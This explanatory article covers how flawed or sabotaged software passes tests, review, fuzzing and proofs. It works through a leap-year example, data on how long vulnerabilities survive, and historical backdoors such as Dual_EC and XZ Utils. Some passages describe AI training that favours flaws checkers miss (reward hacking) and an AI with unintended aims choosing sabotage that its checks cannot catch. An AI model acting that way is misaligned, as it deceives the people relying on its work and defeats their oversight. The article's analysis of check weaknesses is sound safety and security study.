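# Flawed AI outputs that pass human and automated checks

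## What does it mean for a flawed output to pass its checks?

A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work before it is used. In software, the usual checks are tests, automated analysis and review by another person; mathematical proof is rarer. Each detects only some kinds of error, so a program can pass every check its developers ran and still contain a serious mistake, a security hole or deliberate sabotage. Programmers have always had this problem, but it is harder when an AI system produces the code, analysis or design, because people often cannot tell why a trained model wrote what it did.

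A small program can show how this happens. Suppose a programmer, human or AI, writes a function that decides whether a year is a leap year by checking whether it is divisible by 4. A colleague tries 2000, 2020, 2023 and 2024, gets four correct answers, and the function goes into use. But the function counts every century year as a leap year. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be.

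| Year | Correct answer | The function's answer | Did the colleague test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | no | yes | no |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2020 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2023 | no | no | yes |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2100 | no | yes | no |

The function produces 100 leap years in every 400, while the calendar has 97, so it is wrong in 3 years out of 400. It makes no errors between 1901 and 2099, so a person could use it for a lifetime without getting a wrong answer. The test on 2000 can't reveal the error, even though 2000 is a century year, because the right rule and the wrong one agree on it. A function that answered yes for every even year would also pass all four tests.

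### What each kind of check would have found

Whether anyone catches the error depends first on what they compare the code with. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that verification always needs a reference, such as a specification (a statement of what an output must and must not do), a coding standard, a security policy or a list of common weaknesses. A checker could compare the leap-year function with the calendar's actual rule or with "divisible by 4", and one who uses the second will find no error.

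A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A single test at 2100 exposes the flaw, but somebody has to think of trying that year. Black and colleagues distinguish between tests that developers derive from the specification and tests that they derive from the code. If a program stores up to 100 items in one way and larger numbers in another, a developer who reads the code has a reason to try 99, 100 and 101. The code of the one-line function gives no such reason to try 2100, because its author left out the century rule.

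Coverage, the common measure of thorough testing, does not help here either. It is the share of the code's statements that run at least once during the tests, so any test of a one-line function reaches 100 percent. Black and colleagues recommend at least 80 percent coverage but warn that even very high coverage guarantees little.

Testing every input would show whether a program is correct, but this is infeasible for most programs. The leap-year function is an exception. Both the right rule and the wrong one repeat every 400 years, so comparing the function's output with the right answer for 400 consecutive years is enough to check it for all years. Hillel Wayne, who writes about software correctness, describes this kind of shortcut in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. The tester proves that inputs fall into classes whose members all behave alike, then tests one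 member of each class. The title paraphrases the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, and Wayne argues that the saying holds for most programs but not all.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. If a fuzzer draws years at random from a full 400-year cycle, the chance that *n* draws all miss the three bad years is (397/400)ⁿ. That is about one half after 92 draws and one in a hundred after 612, which a computer can run almost instantly. But a fuzzer can hit a bad year without detecting the error, because fuzzers typically monitor only gross behaviour such as crashes, and a function can return a wrong answer without crashing. Black and colleagues give an example of another difficulty: a fuzzer restricted to valid dates within 20 years of today may never reach the leap-century calculations.

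Static analysis tools, often called scanners, search code for patterns that indicate flaws, without running the code. They are good at finding buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory) and SQL injection (inserting malicious commands into a database query), for example. They do worse on authentication, access control and the insecure use of cryptography, and almost all raise some false alarms. Dividing a number by 4 matches no dangerous pattern, so a scanner would flag it only if somebody had already added a rule about leap years. Many tools let users add such rules.

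Course slides from the University of Washington (2014) describe code review as "people reading each others' code". A reviewer who knows the century rule sees the error in seconds, but one who learned at school that leap years come every four years approves the line. Black and colleagues advise focused manual review of small pieces of risky code, typically under 100 lines, guided by specific questions. "Is this right for 1900?" would be such a question, while a general one like "Does this look right?" would probably not be enough.

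A formal proof is a machine-checked mathematical demonstration that a program meets a formal statement of what it should do. No proof exists that the program meets the calendar's leap-year rule, and an attempt to find one fails at the century years. The program can be proved to meet the statement "answers yes exactly when 4 divides the year", but it still gets 2100 wrong. As Wayne points out, a proof shows that a program conforms to a specification, which may be wrong, incomplete or dependent on an assumption that fails in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

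In his own example, he wrote a function that returns the item just before a given item in a list, with a formal statement of what it should do. He noticed that the statement was false for some lists only when he was checking his article for errors. The proof tool had failed to verify the code, so his mistake let no bad code through, but a mistake that made the statement too lenient could have. In a warning quoted in the University of Washington slides, the computer scientist Donald Knuth told readers of a piece of his own code that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

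### Miss rates

The miss rate of a check is the share of flawed outputs, or of individual flaws, that it fails to catch. Measuring it requires knowing where the flaws are, so researchers run planted-flaw studies, in which they give reviewers material with known flaws and count how many the reviewers miss. Each miss rate applies to a particular kind of flaw. For example, the colleague's four tests have a miss rate of 100 percent for functions whose only error is counting years such as 1900 and 2100 as leap years, and 0 percent for functions that fail to count 2000 as one.

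A miss rate also differs from the share of *accepted* outputs that are flawed, which is the figure a user of the work most wants. If 200 of 1,000 programs are flawed, a check that misses a quarter of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one will accept 850 programs, of which 50, or about 6 percent, are flawed. If only 20 were flawed, the same check would accept 985, of which 5, or about half a percent, would be flawed. So a low rate of failures in use may reflect a good check or a careful author, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

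How much a second checker helps depends on whether it overlooks different flaws from the first. Two reviewers who each miss 30 percent of flaws would together miss 9 percent if their misses were independent, but still 30 percent if they overlooked exactly the same flaws. The tendency of different checkers to overlook the same flaws is called correlated misses. The leap-year function is a good candidate for it, because the programmer, the tester and the person who wrote the specification could easily all believe that leap years come every four years.

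### Three origins of one flaw

The discussion so far doesn't depend on how the wrong rule got into the code. This could have happened in at least three ways, all of which produce the same line of code.

It may be an honest mistake by an author who did not know the century rule, or forgot it, and would have fixed the line if anyone had pointed it out.

When a flawed output passes its checks, training may have favoured the flaw because checkers overlook it. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their attempts at a task and adjusting the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score comes from tests and reviewers, training tends to remove the errors they catch, since only those lower the score. Where the flawed version is also shorter, easier to produce or more appealing to a reviewer, training can push the model towards it even if no one, including the model, has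 decided to deceive.

The problem is worse when the check itself is wrong. Microsoft acknowledges in *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* that Excel makes this error, so a developer who took the expected answers from Excel would write a test for 1900 that a correct leap-year function fails and an incorrect one passes. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is called reward hacking. How much of it reaches delivered work is an empirical question.

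The flaw may also be deliberate. It could come from a human attacker, or from an AI system that acts against its users because someone tampered with it or because its training gave it unintended aims.

Computer security has long distinguished accidental flaws from intentional ones. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) classified 50 documented flaws by how they had entered the system. They counted 32 as inadvertent and 18 as intentional, including 8 that involved no malice. They did not choose the 50 at random, and they warn against treating the proportions as typical. An intentional flaw can be nonmalicious because a feature that a programmer adds for a good reason, such as remote debugging, can also let outsiders in. The taxonomy has no separate category for flaws that training selected, which are neither random mistakes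 nor something anyone planned.

### Vulnerabilities, backdoors and sabotage

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. Definitions vary, and NIST's *vulnerability* entry lists more than a dozen, many of which also cover weak procedures and internal controls. In a program that prints wall calendars, the leap-year error is a nuisance, not a security problem. The same error is a vulnerability in a bank's program that counts the days between two dates, because it adds a nonexistent 29 February 2100. A customer who deposits a large sum on 28 February that year and withdraws it on 1 March collects two days' interest for one night.

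A backdoor is a vulnerability put in on purpose that anyone who knows about it can use. Not every definition requires intent. NIST's main definition of *backdoor* is an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* cites a definition that does require intent, "an intentionally designed vulnerability", from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy body. If the bank's programmer knew the calendar and wrote the short rule so that a friend could collect the extra interest, the line is a backdoor.

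Sabotage is broader still. It means deliberately making work fail or do harm while it appears sound, and it doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the flaw later. A programmer who wanted the bank's accounts to go wrong in 2100 would only have to leave the line of code in place.

Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding any of these. They mostly check whether the program does what it should, and a program with a missing permission check still does that for its legitimate users. Black and colleagues therefore also recommend negative tests, which attempt things the software must not allow, because a failure to check credentials often causes neither a crash nor an incorrect output.

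### Why the output alone seldom shows the origin

A leap-year rule that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 doesn't show whether its author was ignorant, trained into a shortcut or dishonest. Excel's date error is a real example. According to Microsoft, the earlier spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, which made leap years easier for the program to handle and harmed almost no date calculations. Microsoft then copied the assumption into Excel so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Both programs give the same wrong date, Lotus 1-2-3 because of a simplification and Excel because Microsoft chose to copy it. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether the Lotus programmers knew they were wrong, and the title of Windows Central's *The Lotus guys probably figured it didn't matter to be wrong* is a guess.

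Landwehr and colleagues were more hopeful. They conceded that intention is hard to define and that an author could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident, but they expected people to be able to tell the two apart in practice, since nobody writes a Trojan horse (a program that poses as useful while abusing its user's rights) by accident. That is reasonable for a whole hidden program, but much less so for a missing condition or a wrong boundary, which honest programmers often produce. Any evidence that such a flaw was intentional has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier drafts, messages, or the same odd error recurring where it benefits the same party.

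The origin of a flaw matters because it affects how informative a check's miss rate is. Landwehr and colleagues argued that more review and testing may work reasonably well if most flaws are accidental, but is much less likely to help if the important ones are malicious. More trustworthy programmers and more penetration testing (hiring people to attack the system) may then be a better use of resources. Some accidental flaws are of kinds the checks detect, and others are not. Training that rewards passing the checks shifts flaws towards the kinds they miss, and a saboteur who knows the checks chooses those kinds deliberately. A check that catches nine in ten accidental flaws might therefore catch none of the saboteur's.

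One proposal for using advanced AI safely is to give it only work whose results people can verify. Its appeal is that the system's motives seem irrelevant if the results are right. But the proposal is only as safe as the checks people actually carry out, which may be far weaker than the checks they could carry out. The colleague who approved the leap-year function made only four comparisons with the correct rule, even though the function is about as easy to check as a program can be and 400 comparisons would have covered every year.

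## How long do serious mistakes survive in reviewed and tested software?

Large open-source projects record and date every change to their code. When developers fix a vulnerability, researchers can search that record for the change that introduced it and work out how long the flaw went unfixed. In mature, widely used software, such flaws usually last several years, and some have lasted for decades.

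Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to measure how long security flaws survive in software in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They matched 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 C or C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox and Chromium browsers and the encryption library OpenSSL, to the changes that fixed them. They defined a flaw's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it.

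### Dating a flaw

The original mistake is harder to date than its fix. The researchers looked up which earlier change had last touched each line that the fix removed, or each line next to those it added. They then averaged the dates of those changes, weighting each by the number of lines it accounted for. If three lines dated from 2012 and one from 2016, the estimate would be 2013.

The researchers tested the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins people had already traced, most of them Linux flaws from the records of Ubuntu's security team. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method overestimated it by 117 days. It was close to useless for a single flaw, because its errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. The errors largely cancel when averaged over many flaws, and with 100 flaws the margin of error falls to about 176 days either way. An earlier method,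 by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, underestimated the mean by 347 days on the same cases. The 1,171 cases came from only three projects (Linux, Chromium and the Apache web server), so the figures for the other eight projects, including OpenSSL, assume that the method works equally well there.

The researchers obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of the flaws. The mean was 1,501 days, or about 4 years, and the median just under 3.

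| Project | Flaws matched to a fix | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1,580 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | 277 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 1,498 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 1,473 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Apache web server | 132 | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| OpenSSL | 144 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| tcpdump (network analysis) | 115 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All 11 projects | 5,914 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

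Chromium, Firefox and Linux account for about three quarters of the matched flaws, which lowers the overall mean. If every project is weighted equally, the mean is 5.3 years.

Other counts also show long lifetimes. Cook (2016), in *Security bug lifetime*, used Ubuntu's records for 557 Linux kernel flaws to estimate a lifetime of roughly five years. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the 3,663 flaws it covers went unfixed for more than a year.

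### The chance of discovery hardly changes with age

The lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve, the pattern of radioactive decay. If the mean lifetime is *m* years, the share of flaws still unfixed *t* years after their introduction is e^(−t/m). With a mean of 4 years, that gives:

- after 1 year, e^(−1/4), or about 78 percent
- after 4 years, e^(−1), or about 37 percent
- after 10 years, e^(−10/4), or about 8 percent

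These are shares of the flaws that somebody eventually fixed. The curve fits the data well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98 percent of the lifetimes. It stops fitting beyond that because the age of the code limits how long a flaw can last.

On this curve, a flaw has about a 22 percent chance of being fixed in the coming year, whatever its age. If developers found the obvious flaws first, that chance should fall as flaws get older, because the hard ones would remain. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the flaws in a given project are about equally hard to find and are found in random order. They also sorted the flaws into six broad types, such as memory errors and faulty input checks, and found no significant difference in lifetime between types within Linux, Firefox or Chromium.

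A much larger count gives a different result for bug types. *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a post on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, covers 125,183 Linux bugs of all kinds. Race conditions (errors that appear only when two operations overlap in time) lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for crashes caused by null pointers. The post classified bugs by keywords in developers' messages, which is crude, but the result is plausible because a flaw that needs unlucky timing is hard to trigger even on purpose.

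### What changed when fuzzers arrived

Fuzzers came into wide use for open-source software around 2016, and they are especially good at exposing memory errors. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore expected the average lifetime of memory flaws to rise at first, as fuzzers found very old ones, and then to drop as fuzzers caught new ones quickly. They could compare memory flaws with other flaws only in Linux, where both followed the same trend.

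The researchers suggest that fuzzing a large system is never finished. A fuzzing project on Linux's USB code found one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different tool later found more in versions that had already been fuzzed extensively. Missing data may also explain part of the result. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by the fuzzer syzkaller, but most of these never received the catalogue number they needed to be included in the study. Developers fixed some of them before the next release, which is what fuzzing is meant to achieve.

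Pebblebed reports that bugs are being found faster. The share found within a year rose from 0 percent for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69 percent for those introduced in 2022. The 2010 figure is hard to believe because the count includes only fixes tagged with the change that introduced the bug. Few developers probably added those tags in 2010 and 2011, so the count would miss bugs that were fixed quickly in those years.

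In the full dataset of Alexopoulos and colleagues, the average age of flaws when they were fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers think it more likely that developers are adding flaws about as fast as they fix them than that they are introducing fewer and working through an old backlog. Clearing a backlog would have changed the mix of young and old flaws, but the distribution of ages kept its exponential shape. Vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, however, and in Chromium the gap is widening, which the researchers take as a hopeful sign that some old code has become sound.

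### Debian's predictable keys

Averages are little help in explaining why the checks failed. In 2006, Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a running program uses memory, flagged OpenSSL for reading memory that no one had set to a value. The maintainers of Debian, a version of Linux, stopped the warnings by removing the lines responsible. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* shows that one of those lines already carried the comment "purify complains", which referred to another such tool.

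A change to OpenSSL's code removed nearly all the randomness that the software used to create secret keys. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that the altered code mixed in the length of each block of random data but left out the data itself. The main thing that still varied was the process ID, a number that the operating system assigns to each running program, and at the time there were only 32,768 possible IDs. An attacker could generate every possible key of a given kind within hours or days.

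Every check on a single key would have passed, because each key was valid and encrypted data correctly, but different machines were producing the same keys. A tester who generated a thousand keys in a row on one computer would probably have seen no repeats, since Linux normally assigns process IDs in sequence. With keys of the same kind from many machines, and process IDs spread evenly, about 213 keys would have been enough for a 50% chance that two matched.

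Some users came across matching keys. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a former system administrator recalls noticing in 2007 that more than half of the company's new virtual servers had the same key. The administrator couldn't reproduce the problem, because typing a few extra commands to investigate changed the process ID and therefore the key, so they replaced the duplicates and moved on. In early May 2008, GitHub found that some users could open other people's repositories. In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability*, Palmer (2024) recalls that his own recent change to the login software was initially suspected, until a second pair of strangers turned up with matching keys.

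Luciano Bello found the cause, which both investigations had missed, and Debian published its warning on 13 May 2008. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008) dates the first affected version to 17 September 2006, so the flaw lasted about 20 months.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a mistake in OpenSSL's own code, reached users in March 2012. To check that a connection is still alive, one computer can send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL returned as many bytes as the request stated without checking that the message was that long. An attacker could therefore send one byte, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys. According to *Heartbleed*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, an attacker could take 64 kilobytes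 at a time, repeat the attack at will and leave no trace.

A test request that states its true length gets the correct reply. Exposing Heartbleed takes a request that overstates its length, which is the kind of negative test that Black and colleagues recommend. Even a fuzzer that sent one could have missed the flaw, because reading a little too much memory seldom crashes a program. Users had no odd behavior to notice either, unlike with Debian's duplicate keys. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed separately while looking for security problems. This was about two years after its release, which is quick for an OpenSSL flaw.

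### A crash that looked impossible

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes far older flaws that Anthropic's AI model found in 2026, before the company gave it to selected partners under Project Glasswing. The oldest dated from 1998 and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections.

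Computers number the bytes they send each other so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. If some go missing, the receiver can acknowledge a later range, which leaves a hole. OpenBSD keeps a list of these holes. When a new acknowledgement arrived, the code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was harmless on its own.

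The code had a second flaw. If one acknowledgement closed the only hole on the list and also required a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. For this to happen, the start of the acknowledged range had to be both at or below the start of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. No number should satisfy both conditions, but byte numbers are 32-bit values that wrap around to zero. OpenBSD compared them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which gives the wrong answer when they are about 2 billion apart. The code didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could place it that far away and make both comparisons come out true.

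Genuine traffic never contains such a value, and random traffic would rarely contain one. If the start of the hole and the highest acknowledged byte are 1,000 apart, at most about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starting values satisfy both comparisons. The connection must also have exactly one hole. A reviewer would have had to notice the missing check and then question whether a condition that looked impossible really was. Anthropic's search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, but it also produced several dozen other findings.

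### A video with 65,536 slices

Many services depend on FFmpeg, software for reading and writing video. Testers have fuzzed it so heavily that researchers have written papers on how best to fuzz it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in its code for H.264, a common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. The table can only hold numbers up to 65,535, but the slice counter can go much higher. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with the value 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one, counting from zero, is also number 65,535. At the edge of that slice, FFmpeg can then mistake an empty table entry for a neighbouring block in the same slice and write outside the memory set aside for the frame.

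Ordinary video never gets close to the threshold, because it uses a handful of slices per frame. Each slice contains at least one block, and an ultra-high-definition frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels has 32,400 blocks, so giving every block its own slice would reach only half the threshold.

A fuzzer generating random files is also very unlikely to trigger the bug, because it would have to produce 65,536 slices in a row that FFmpeg accepts. If each acceptable slice had a 99.9 percent chance of being followed by another, the chance of reaching that number would be less than one in 10²⁸. Modern fuzzers keep inputs that make the program run new code, but that doesn't help here because the eleventh slice runs the same code as the tenth. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had already run the affected line without catching the problem.

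The age of this flaw depends on which change it is counted from. The faulty use of 65,535 dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues count from 2010 and get 16 years. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first change that contributed to a flaw, so they might well have got 23.

### Does a long lifetime mean that the checks are weak?

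Only partly, because several things besides the quality of the checks affect how long a flaw lasts.

A flaw's lifetime can be measured only after someone finds it, so measured lifetimes make survival look shorter than it is. Suppose a project has 200 flaws and developers eventually find and fix half of them, with a mean lifetime of 4 years. After ten years, 108 of the 200 remain, or 54 percent, but an estimate based only on the lifetimes of the fixed flaws would be 8 percent. Nobody knows the proportion for real software. The OpenBSD flaw would have been missing from lifetime data until 2026.

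The choice of flaws, by contrast, makes survival times look longer. Developers often fix a mistake before it reaches users or gets a catalogue number, and studies of vulnerabilities mostly miss these quick fixes. In Pebblebed's count of Linux bugs of every kind, the mean lifetime is 2.1 years and the median is 0.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.7 years for catalogued Linux vulnerabilities. Pebblebed's count also omits the many fixes without a tag, and recent bugs have not had time to become old. People remember the four cases above because they were severe, strange or very old, so those cases are not typical either.

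How long a flaw survives also depends on how many people looked for it. A flaw can last ten years because fifty reviewers missed it or because no one read the file, and only the first reflects badly on review. A mean lifetime of 4 years corresponds to a discovery rate of 0.25 a year, which could come from one inspection every four years that never misses a flaw or from ten inspections a year that each miss 97.5 percent of flaws. Lifetimes therefore can't be converted into miss rates, and treating them as miss rates makes the checks look worse than they are. Differences within Linux are consistent with uneven scrutiny. Pebblebed gives mean lifetimes of about 4 years for two niche networking systems and 1.4 years for graphics code, which developers test much more heavily. But neglect can't explain the FFmpeg case, and for people who install the software it makes no difference whether a check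 failed or never took place.

Many old flaws also did little harm, which makes the record less alarming. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could easily use the FFmpeg flaw to do more than crash the program. But more harmful flaws don't seem to be found sooner. In an updated count of 668 Linux flaws, Cook (2016) found that high-severity flaws had lasted 6.2 years on average and low-severity ones 5.5. Only three were rated critical, too few to draw conclusions from. These ratings measure what an attacker could do, and ordinary users have no reason to look for a flaw that is harmless until someone exploits it. Some past harm may also be unknown, since an attacker who finds a flaw has every reason to keep quiet about it.

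Finally, a mistake's lifetime is counted only until developers fix the code, so it leaves out the time that people keep running the old version. The day after Heartbleed became public, readers of LWN's *The OpenSSL "heartbleed" vulnerability* (2014) were exchanging commands for finding programs that still had the old library in memory after an update. The Debian flaw had produced weak keys, so users had to replace their keys as well as the software. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day after that flaw was announced and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable on the fourth day, 30 percent were still vulnerable almost six months later.

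## How have deliberate backdoors been found, and how late?

Accidental flaws in mature software usually last for years. The deliberate backdoors below lasted from a day to more than seven years, and people reading the code exposed only some of them.

| Backdoor | How long it stood | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (2003) | about a day | a nightly comparison of two copies of the source |
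| Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number standard (2006) | 14 months until a public warning, over 7 years until NIST advised against it | mathematical analysis, then leaked documents |
| Juniper network devices (2012) | over 3 years | an internal code review |
| XZ Utils (2024) | about 5 weeks | slow logins and error messages |

### The 2003 attempt on Linux

In 2003 Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel's source in BitKeeper. Its maker, BitMover, also published a copy through an older system, CVS, because some developers disliked BitKeeper. On 4 November someone added two lines directly to the CVS copy, apparently after breaking into the server. The lines would have let anyone with an account on a Linux machine take full control of it.

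Every night BitMover compared checksums (short numerical fingerprints) of the public files with those of its own copy, and one file didn't match. Three entries in its history lacked the usual pointer to an approved change. In *BK2CVS problem*, the company's founder, McVoy (2003), reported the discrepancy to the kernel mailing list and called it "not a big deal". Another developer asked to see the lines, and within half an hour of McVoy posting them, several readers had recognised a backdoor. McVoy replied that he had missed what the lines did.

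Those readers had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they knew someone had added the two lines without permission. McVoy knew this too and still didn't recognize what the lines were for.

McVoy said BitMover found and fixed the problem in under 24 hours. Linus Torvalds, who runs the kernel project, said the lines could not have reached an official release because he took changes only by email or through BitKeeper. McVoy was less sure, because a developer using the CVS copy could have unknowingly sent the lines in as part of a larger change. Lemos (2003) reported for CNET News that the public database went offline after the discovery. McVoy promised more frequent comparisons and digital signatures to prove who had made each change, which another kernel developer had been requesting for years. Ten years later, nobody had identified the intruder, according to Freedom to Tinker's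 *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013).

A comparison like BitMover's doesn't require anyone to understand the code, because any difference from the approved copy is suspicious. But it doesn't detect a malicious change that arrives through the approved route.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make secret keys with a random-number generator, which turns a small secret state into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later number. The generator Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. From state *s*, it outputs x(*s*Q) with 16 bits removed, then moves to state x(*s*P), where x( ) is a point's first coordinate.

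Working back from *s*Q to *s* is infeasible, and this is supposed to protect the state. But there is always some number *d* for which P = *d*Q, and whoever chose P and Q may have kept it. With *d*, that person can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, recover *s*Q and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the result gives the next state and therefore every later output. Nobody else can calculate *d* from P and Q, or tell whether anyone has it.

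*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) shows that people inside the process came across the problem early. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, one of the standard's two listed authors, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, answered that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had blocked a safer way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had missed the significance. Two people at the company Certicom discovered the attack by January 2005 but apparently did not report it to ANSI, the American standards body preparing a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did report it to ANSI in 2005.

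NIST could have generated a new Q by the safer method, which would have made it much harder for anyone to know *d*. Instead it added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, advised them not to, and allowed certification only with the original points. In spring 2006 outside cryptographers showed that the generator's output was also measurably biased, but NIST published the standard that June without correcting the bias.

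In August 2007 Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the possible backdoor at a public conference. Cryptographers soon regarded the generator as dead, but NIST declined to withdraw it, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Only someone who had the numbers could have supplied that evidence, but NIST could have replaced Q without it.

Dual_EC meanwhile spread to dozens of commercial software libraries and became the default in one sold by RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in the deal that made Dual_EC the default. In September 2013 newspapers described leaked NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using the generator, six years after the public warning. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft of a revised standard and began a review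 of how it develops cryptographic standards. The revised standard became final a year later.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. He also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in real life. By then, Bernstein and colleagues had helped test the attack on real products by replacing the products' points with ones for which the team knew *d*. In the worst case, recovering the generator's state took under three seconds for one version of RSA's library and about three hours for Microsoft's. The *d* for the official Q has never become public, so the experiment shows that the weakness was usable but not whether the NSA used it.

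The same tests showed that a version of OpenSSL had been certified even though it failed its own self-test whenever it was set to use Dual_EC, so probably nobody had ever run it that way.

### A second intruder uses the same weakness

In 2008 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, added Dual_EC, with its own Q, to devices that encrypt traffic between offices. In 2012 someone changed that Q in Juniper's source code. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), anyone who knew the new *d* could then decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper announced the change in December 2015, after an internal code review.

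No test of the devices' output could have revealed the swap, because the numbers looked equally random before and after it to anyone without *d*. Juniper believed it was also protected by a second generator that scrambled Dual_EC's output before use. That generator never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product did not notice. Researchers who already suspected a bug in the routine also overlooked the cause until one of them spotted it.

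In its first repair, Juniper restored its own Q but kept Dual_EC. The company committed to removing the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings. The intruders had used a weakness that the NSA may have built for itself. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, reported that the intruders were a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

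### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is compression software included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. Over the next two years Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust, while a group of apparently fake accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan then became a maintainer too. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let anyone holding a particular secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

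Hardly anyone was in a position to check. The attacker had the authority to approve changes, and Linux distributions packaged what the project released.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor without having set out to audit XZ. Over some weeks he noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, where he wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

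Valgrind's warnings had led Debian's maintainers to break OpenSSL in 2006, but its warnings about xz pointed to a real problem. Jia Tan, who had planted the backdoor, was also responsible for responding to the warnings. Jia Tan discussed "fixes" on several mailing lists and released a second version to stop the warnings.

The affected versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. Distributions went back to older versions, and Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, delayed a test release by a week while it rebuilt every package. The original maintainer published a clean version in May. In August 2025, a security company found that at least 35 ready-made system images on a public download site still contained the backdoor.

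The backdoor was found in five weeks, compared with an average of four years for accidental flaws, but review had little to do with that. Freund investigated because one step of the backdoor was slow. A more efficient version could well have reached ordinary users.

### Can reading the source ever be enough?

Part of the XZ backdoor was present only in the packages that Jia Tan released, so a reviewer who read only the public source repository would have missed it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, had made a more general argument in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Computers run the machine code that a compiler produces from the source code people read. The compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one.

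Thompson described a compiler with two alterations. The first adds a backdoor to the login program when the compiler compiles it. The second adds both alterations to any new copy of the compiler. Once this compiler has compiled itself, the attacker can delete both alterations from its source code. The compiler and every later version built with it will still add the backdoor, so someone could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong.

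David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling in his 2009 dissertation. It applies when people suspect a compiler and have its source code.

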